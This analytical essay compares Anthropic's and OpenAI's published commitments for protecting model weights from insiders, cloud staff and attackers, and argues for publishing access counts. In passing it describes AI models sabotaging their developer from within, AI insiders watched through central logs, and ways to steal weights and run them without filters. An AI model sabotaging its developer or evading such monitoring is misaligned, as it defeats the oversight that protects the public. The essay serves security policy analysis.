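Describing current security doesn't commit a developer to maintaining it. Anthropic has made such commitments, but it has changed how it makes them. In older versions of its policy, the company named the safeguards that each level of AI capability required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the last resort for a model it couldn't secure was to delete the weights.

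Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace.

Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for model weights, though the specific measures may change as long as they stay at least as robust. It could therefore replace two-party approval with another control that it judged equally strong. This flexibility is useful if, for instance, a controlled environment makes direct access unnecessary, but outsiders would have to accept Anthropic's judgement that the new control is as good.

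Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and either keep to the safeguards it describes there or report noteworthy changes. For example, if it stopped requiring a second employee's approval, it should say so in a later report. The rule is less useful to outsiders where details are redacted, because they can't compare those passages across reports.

Version 3.4 also sets out Anthropic's plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state.

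Anthropic's plan is broader than a log of reads of model weights. It's reasonable to expect the plan to include those reads, but Anthropic hasn't promised that it will. The company doesn't say whether "critical" activities include every read of a stored checkpoint, how long it will keep the logs, or whether administrators who can access the weights can also edit the logs.

Anthropic puts its targets and progress in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the targets as public goals that it will grade openly, not hard commitments. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal concerned how many people can access the weights.

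### The wording of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. It serves as both the company's published framework under California's law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. Because California requires developers to follow what they publish, its wording may matter more than it would in a blog post.

The first row of the framework's table of security measures covers "unreleased model weights". OpenAI doesn't define the term, which could mean the weights of models it hasn't launched yet, or all weights it hasn't made public, including those behind ChatGPT. The second reading fits the laws better, because they deal with secret weights, and a model's weights usually stay secret after launch.

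According to this row, encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls protect the weights. OpenAI gives multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of access controls. The present tense indicates that these controls exist, but they may not apply in every case. A developer that required two approvers for its final weights and none for its checkpoints could write the same sentence. OpenAI was firmer in its June 2024 account of its AccessManager system, where it said that the policy for storage holding weights required multi-party approval.

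The 2024 account also said that grants expired unless renewed. The 2026 table doesn't mention expiry, so it is no longer among the practices OpenAI has put in writing for regulators. OpenAI may well have kept the practice, since it says the table is not a complete list.

The next row covers employees who work with the model's parameters through an interface. OpenAI limits this access to authorised staff, restricts its rate and says it is "subject to monitoring". It also says that "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged", which refers to recording who is given permission, while the "detailed logging" in the first row presumably includes a record of what people do with the weights.

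A developer needs records of both reads and grants. If it logs every read but only some grants, its matching program will raise false alarms about people who had permission, and the security team may start to ignore the alarms. Because of the word "may", OpenAI's sentence is consistent with logging no grants at all. But the word could simply be legal caution, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI doesn't log them.

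The same row contains the only mention of reviews. OpenAI says the access controls for the interface are "subject to regular review" but gives no interval, while the EU code sets a maximum of six months between audits of who has access. It's also unclear what the reviewers check. They might remove people who no longer need access, or only confirm that the login system works as designed.

OpenAI's other main safety document is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to severe risks. OpenAI says that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework covers cases where it does more than the law requires. OpenAI may therefore have practices that the legal document doesn't mention.

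OpenAI has committed to reassessing the governance framework at least once a year and to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Readers can therefore at least follow changes in the wording, and would see if a later version replaced "may be" with "is" or dropped multi-party approval.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security is meant to stop. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The change is in a footnote, and it has prompted the longest public argument about any of these documents.

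"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access, not skill. It covers people who can request access to systems that process weights as well as those who always have it. A newly hired engineer who may request a two-hour grant is therefore a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department who can't request access is a basic one.

Under this definition, moving to on-request access brings more insiders into the scope of ASL-3 only if it reduces the number of people eligible for access. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 200 of them have permanent access to systems that process weights. All 200 are outside the scope. If the company removes their permanent access but lets each of them request it, all 200 remain outside. If it also makes 180 of them ineligible, those 180 become basic insiders whom its security must be able to stop, and only 20 remain outside. If it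 let every employee request access, no insiders would be in scope.

ASL-3 is therefore weaker on this point than RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop insiders.

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections eight days after the change. *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. Some of the arguments for this accusation are stronger than others.

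Anthropic described the number of people excluded as relatively small, but didn't say how many employees can access "systems that process model weights" or what those systems are. Greenblatt guessed that the exclusion covers everyone who can work on the weights by any route other than a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. The lack of a figure is the most convincing part of the criticism, because Anthropic could have published one.

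Greenblatt also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against outsiders. Organised criminals are still in scope, and they commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. If an employee could steal the weights, a criminal who controlled that employee's account might be able to steal them too.

This is only partly right. Malware on an engineer's laptop can't touch a physical security key, and a thief on another continent can't log in from an approved device. A company could therefore stop many attackers who use stolen accounts, even if it couldn't stop the accounts' owners. But once an engineer is granted access, malware already on the laptop can use that access, and Greenblatt's argument then applies in full.

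Employees can easily judge a company's security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights, and they can complain if the answer is too simple. If the policy isn't meant to stop employees from stealing the weights, finding an easy method no longer shows that the company has broken a commitment.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. ASL-3 addresses two dangers. The first is that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this becomes a serious threat when many people can use an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards than through theft. The second danger comes from models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic was mainly worried that such a model could sabotage the company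 from within, which doesn't require theft.

Greenblatt replied that thieves may want the weights for other reasons. A valuable model could spread widely even if nobody stole it to make weapons, and a careless competitor could use it to speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 also has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, and later models could be much more dangerous than the first one it covers.

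The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which examines the company's risk report from a cybersecurity angle, notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 has additional filters that block dangerous requests. Somebody who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 without any filters. Anthropic may be able to stop a trick for bypassing the filters by updating them, but it can't update a stolen copy.

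Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had failed to meet the old standard when it decided its new model might need ASL-3. Greenblatt had no direct evidence for this and offered innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Outsiders still can't tell which is true. Greenblatt also credited the company for publishing its changes and the reasons for them, and thought other developers had made weaker commitments.

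Anthropic's later documents keep the exclusion but explain it differently. In 2025, the company said the risks didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second explanation is more candid and more useful for judging the company's security, because it concerns what the controls can do.

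The July 2026 policy does discuss malicious insiders with the highest levels of access. It recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, developers restrict what employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with a model. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. Its own plan for that stage relies on the central logs, which could be used to detect a malicious insider but wouldn't necessarily stop one.

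Companies have a practical reason to leave eligible insiders out of scope for now. To stop an engineer with legitimately granted access, a company may need a second person to inspect every command, or a network isolated from the internet. Either would slow research considerably. A company that excludes these insiders should still say how many there are, since the number determines how much risk it has accepted.

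### Staff at the data centres

Anthropic's models also run on computers that belong to other companies, and a second dispute concerns the people who work there. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, starts from the attackers that version 2.2 keeps in scope, one of which is "corporate espionage teams". The argument then has four steps:

1. Claude is available in many cloud regions of Amazon and Google, and since November 2025 through Microsoft, so its weights are on machines in many of their data centres.
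2. A senior executive at one of those companies could order a team to steal the weights.
3. The team could get physical access to a machine, for example by altering the access records or sending a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A skilled team with physical access could read the weights from the machine's memory.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic wasn't highly protected against an attacker it had promised to stop. Habryka objected mainly to the mismatch between Anthropic's policy and its practice, and didn't think using these data centres was reckless.

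Two Anthropic employees replied in the comments. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections apply without exception in every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, including cloud partners. He did not discuss particular partners, but his statement is consistent with the May 2025 report, in which Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections, audit logs and approval for access. These controls should stop a dishonest technician, but they are less reassuring if the attacker is the company that operates them.

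Holden Karnofsky instead answered that the May 2025 change put the threat out of scope. On this reading, cloud staff with access to the systems count as insiders, and he cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support it. He also doubted that the cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level.

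Habryka objected that most readers take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that including cloud staff would raise that to 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted the larger figure and didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

That answer exposed a gap in the definition of sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky had understood them to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, but the policy's definition covers access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky wasn't sure, even after asking colleagues, why Anthropic had worded it that way. A data-centre administrator can have access to a machine without permission to read the weights on it. The literal wording places that administrator outside the scope of ASL-3, whereas on Karnofsky's understanding Anthropic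 has to be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that stealing the weights would be quite difficult for such a person, but wasn't confident.

The attack is probably unlikely. Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6%, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But the argument matters even if no executive ever orders the attack, because it shows that a company and its readers can disagree about whether a published commitment covers dozens of people or thousands. The administrators of every machine that loads the weights, whoever employs them, belong on the inventory's list of people who can reach the weights, as described earlier.

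Karnofsky said they would advocate for the next version of the policy to clarify the point or change it. The rewritten policy no longer contains the footnote, but the February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", so the description of Anthropic's current protections remains ambiguous. Encrypting the weights until they reach a verified processor would reduce the practical problem, because physical access alone would no longer make it easy to read the machine's memory.

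### The missing figures

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. These figures measure effort, and a company could increase both without removing anyone's access to the weights.

Outsiders cannot learn from the published documents how access works in practice. A developer could truthfully publish the sentence "Employees need a second person's approval and receive access for a limited time" if 20 people were eligible and it approved 260 requests and refused 15 last year. It could publish the same sentence if 2,000 people were eligible and it approved 50,000 requests and refused none.

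Five counts would separate these two developers, and each would also tell an attacker something:

| Count | What it would tell the public | What it might tell an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | How many employees could steal the weights or have their accounts stolen | Whether the group is small enough to identify |
| Grants | Whether approvers have time to read each request | How often an account on the list has live access |
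| Refusals | Whether approvers ever say no | How likely a false request is to succeed |
| Uses of emergency accounts | Whether staff treat exceptions as routine | Whether staff are used to the alarm |
| Reads that match no grant | Whether people can get around the approval system | Whether such gaps exist |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published any of them. Both reported in August 2026 that they had reduced standing access, but neither has published how many accounts still have it.

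Counts can mislead, because a company that doesn't log reads will find no unmatched reads, just as a company with perfect control would. A year without refusals is also ambiguous. The figures therefore need a brief explanation of, for example, which buckets the log covers and how approvers handled false requests from the security team.

### Keeping the counts secret or publishing them

Anthropic's reasons for withholding security details are sensible in general. The company redacted text from its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The 2026 policy adds legal duties and personal privacy as reasons for withholding information. Security teams also have to assume that well-funded attackers read everything they publish, and a detail that seems harmless may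 be useful to them when combined with others.

Some of the five counts would help an attacker more than others. A published refusal rate of zero would encourage a thief to try a false access request. If a company disclosed that only six people could open its best model, a foreign intelligence service might identify them from research papers and professional profiles, then try to bribe or threaten them.

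Publication could also change behaviour for the worse. An engineer might hesitate to use an emergency account during a real failure because each use would add to an embarrassing public total. A manager might ask approvers to refuse a few harmless requests to make the refusal rate look healthy.

These objections are weaker against approximate totals published after a delay. Saying that between 25 and 100 people were eligible last year wouldn't identify any of them, and an attacker with an account inside the company can probably find the current list. If knowing the total made theft much easier, the company would have a more serious security problem than the publication of that number.

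The benefit to the public is fairly large because people would otherwise have to trust the company's description, which is sometimes wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which corrected an earlier safety report and described how a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key for models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models.

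The contractors could use the models but took no weights. Their access route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it in April from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Until then, the company's count of known incidents of this kind would presumably not have included it, which is a good reason to have an outsider test the monitoring rather than rely only on the totals.

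The disclosure also shows that a developer can publish specific facts about an access failure once it has fixed the cause. The Next Web reported how long the route was open, how long Mythos Preview was exposed and how quickly Anthropic responded. The number of times staff used an emergency account last year seems less sensitive than those details.

An outside reviewer could see the counts that are too sensitive to publish. Anthropic showed the redacted parts of its 2025 pilot report to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR also received an unredacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. That report concerned sabotage by the model, so METR's review doesn't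 show whether the controls on people who can open the weights are sound.

Anthropic's policy requires this kind of outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the company's conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees some of the company's decisions, can request a review at other times. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and must comment on whether the redactions are justified.

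The July 2026 version also reduced the number of employees who see unredacted reports. Anthropic previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate so widely as the company grows. A developer applies the same principle when it cuts the list of people eligible to open the weights, but sharing the reports with fewer people also leaves fewer employees able to notice a false statement about security.

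It would probably be best for a developer to publish some of the figures and give the rest to an outside auditor. Once a year, after a delay of at least six months, it could publish the number of accounts with standing access, the number of times emergency accounts were used, and a broad range for the number of eligible people. It could give the auditor exact figures for each model, the refusals, and the unmatched reads, and the auditor would say publicly whether this data supports the company's claims.

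The auditor should calculate the figures from the original logs and approval records. If a developer runs its models on another company's machines, the audit should also cover the cloud staff who can reach those machines. Otherwise the developer could report 20 eligible people and leave out a much larger group at its suppliers.
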